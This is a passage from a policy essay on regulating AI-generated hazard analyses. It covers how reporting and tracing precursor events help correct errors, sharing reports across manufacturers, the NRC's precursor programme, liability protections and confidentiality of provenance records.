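| 20% | 10% | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 100% | 10% | 3 | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 7.5 | 88% |

Tracing half of the reports helps as much as persuading everyone to report every precursor. Tracing may be much easier for a manufacturer with a few hundred reports a year, since it already has the reports and the documents.

The calculation assumes that precursors and accidents happen at random and at steady rates, that neither makes the other more likely, and that every precursor has the same chance of being reported and traced. If, for example, one careful hospital sends all the reports and the dangerous situation occurs only at other hospitals, the chance will be lower than the table shows.

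The calculation also assumes that an error is corrected as soon as it is recognised. If such accidents happen once every ten years on average and a correction takes 14 months, as long as GE Hitachi took to reach its conclusion, there is about an 11 percent chance of an accident during the delay. That lowers the chance of correcting the error in time from 37.5 to about 33 percent, or from 75 to about 67 percent. Interim measures, such as a warning to hospitals, could recover some of this loss.

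All the input figures are invented, and the ratio of precursors to accidents varies between systems. MCAS produced one known precursor before the first 737 MAX crash, while more than 15,000 close encounters between airplanes and helicopters preceded the Washington collision. The share of reports traced to an analysis is easier to measure. A regulator could count how many reports in a sample of closed ones identify a contradicted assumption, then count again after adding the four items to the form.

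### When precursors are rare

Some systems will give few warnings to trace. If there is only one precursor per accident, the chance of recognising a precursor before an accident is 50 percent, even if people report and trace every one. In such cases, reporting can't replace a good hazard analysis, and a lack of reported warnings is poor evidence that the analysis was right.

Sharing reports between companies helps prevent the accidents that would follow the first. Suppose ten manufacturers have the same error because they used the same AI model, and each learns only from its own events. With the original figures, each has a 62.5 percent chance of an accident before it recognises a precursor, so about six will have one. If the first accident or recognised precursor at any of them led all ten to correct the error at once, the expected number of accidents would fall to about 0.6.

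This estimate is optimistic, because companies take time to respond and investigators of the first accident might miss the error. Sharing also doesn't improve the chance of a warning before the first accident, since pooling reports from ten companies adds accidents as well as precursors. But sharing makes the fourth item on the form worth the trouble even if each manufacturer sees very few events.

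### Too many reports

Broad triggers can fill a database with events that teach nobody anything new. In the year to June 2014, plants sent the NRC roughly 120 reports of conditions that could have disabled a safety system, compared with a recent average of about 100. Morris attributes about 70 percent of these to boiling water reactors, and about 60 percent of those to brief lapses in the secondary containment, the building that surrounds the reactor's main containment. So about 50 reports, or two in every five, involved the same kind of event, mostly at a few sites.

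The plant owner Exelon asked the NRC to exempt these brief lapses. The agency declined, partly because the rule has no exception for short events, and suggested that plants fix the equipment and procedures that caused them. That was sensible for a few repetitive reports, but the same approach would heavily burden a hospital whose 500 pumps stop twelve times a day. The manufacturer should be able to group events that contradict the same assumption into one report with a count. A regulator should keep the count, because a growing number of harmless events may show that the assumption was wrong.

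The NRC also selects some reports for closer analysis. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that a national laboratory reviews about 100 to 200 reports a year and screens out about 85 percent, leaving roughly 15 to 30. For most events, the threshold for a precursor is a one-in-a-million chance of damage to the reactor core. The NRC set up the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when an inquiry called for systematic study of operating experience across the industry.

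This shows that a small group of specialists can manage a steady flow of reports. But copying the method unchanged would be risky, because the analysts use a model of the plant to estimate the chance of damage. If the model leaves out the same hazard as the original analysis, a serious precursor can get a low score. The NRC partly guards against this by letting reviewers select events based on their experience and by using what it learns to improve its models. A programme for AI-generated analyses should likewise keep any report that contradicts an assumption, even if the existing risk model scores it low.

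### Liability

A company may reasonably worry that reporting its own wrong assumption will give evidence to the next person who sues it. That worry could discourage engineers from looking for the assumption and lead lawyers to rewrite the report entry until it no longer identifies the mistake.

US medical device rules partly solve this problem by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused or contributed to the event. A rule for the four items could add that nobody may use the report by itself to prove fault in a civil case. Courts should still have access to the underlying hazard analysis, test results and event records, because otherwise a company could protect damaging evidence by attaching it to a report.

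Companies also need a reason to report when they would rather stay silent. Under the nuclear supplier rule, a director or responsible officer who knowingly fails to notify the NRC can face a civil penalty. Protecting honest reports while penalising deliberate concealment would make reporting the safer choice for a manager who has just learned of an error. These measures would have less effect on a manager who avoids learning of errors, which is another reason the reporting deadline should run from the event.

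### Confidentiality

The provenance record may contain a patient's details pasted into a prompt, or trade secrets such as a description of an unreleased product. But to search for the same error, other companies only need to know which assumption failed, what kind of product it concerned, and which model and version produced it.

The regulator could publish those facts and keep the rest confidential. This would let it warn the makers of other pumps without naming the company that reported first. The manufacturer would store the full prompt and output, and could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each so that any later changes could be detected.

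Even partial secrecy would prevent outside researchers from checking whether the regulator had connected the right reports. A regulator can miss a danger, as the FAA did in Washington despite having access to most of the relevant data. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law but requires the state to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. A yearly summary of hazard analyses would be too slow to warn others who had made the same error, so the regulator should publish each contradicted assumption as soon as it has removed the confidential details.
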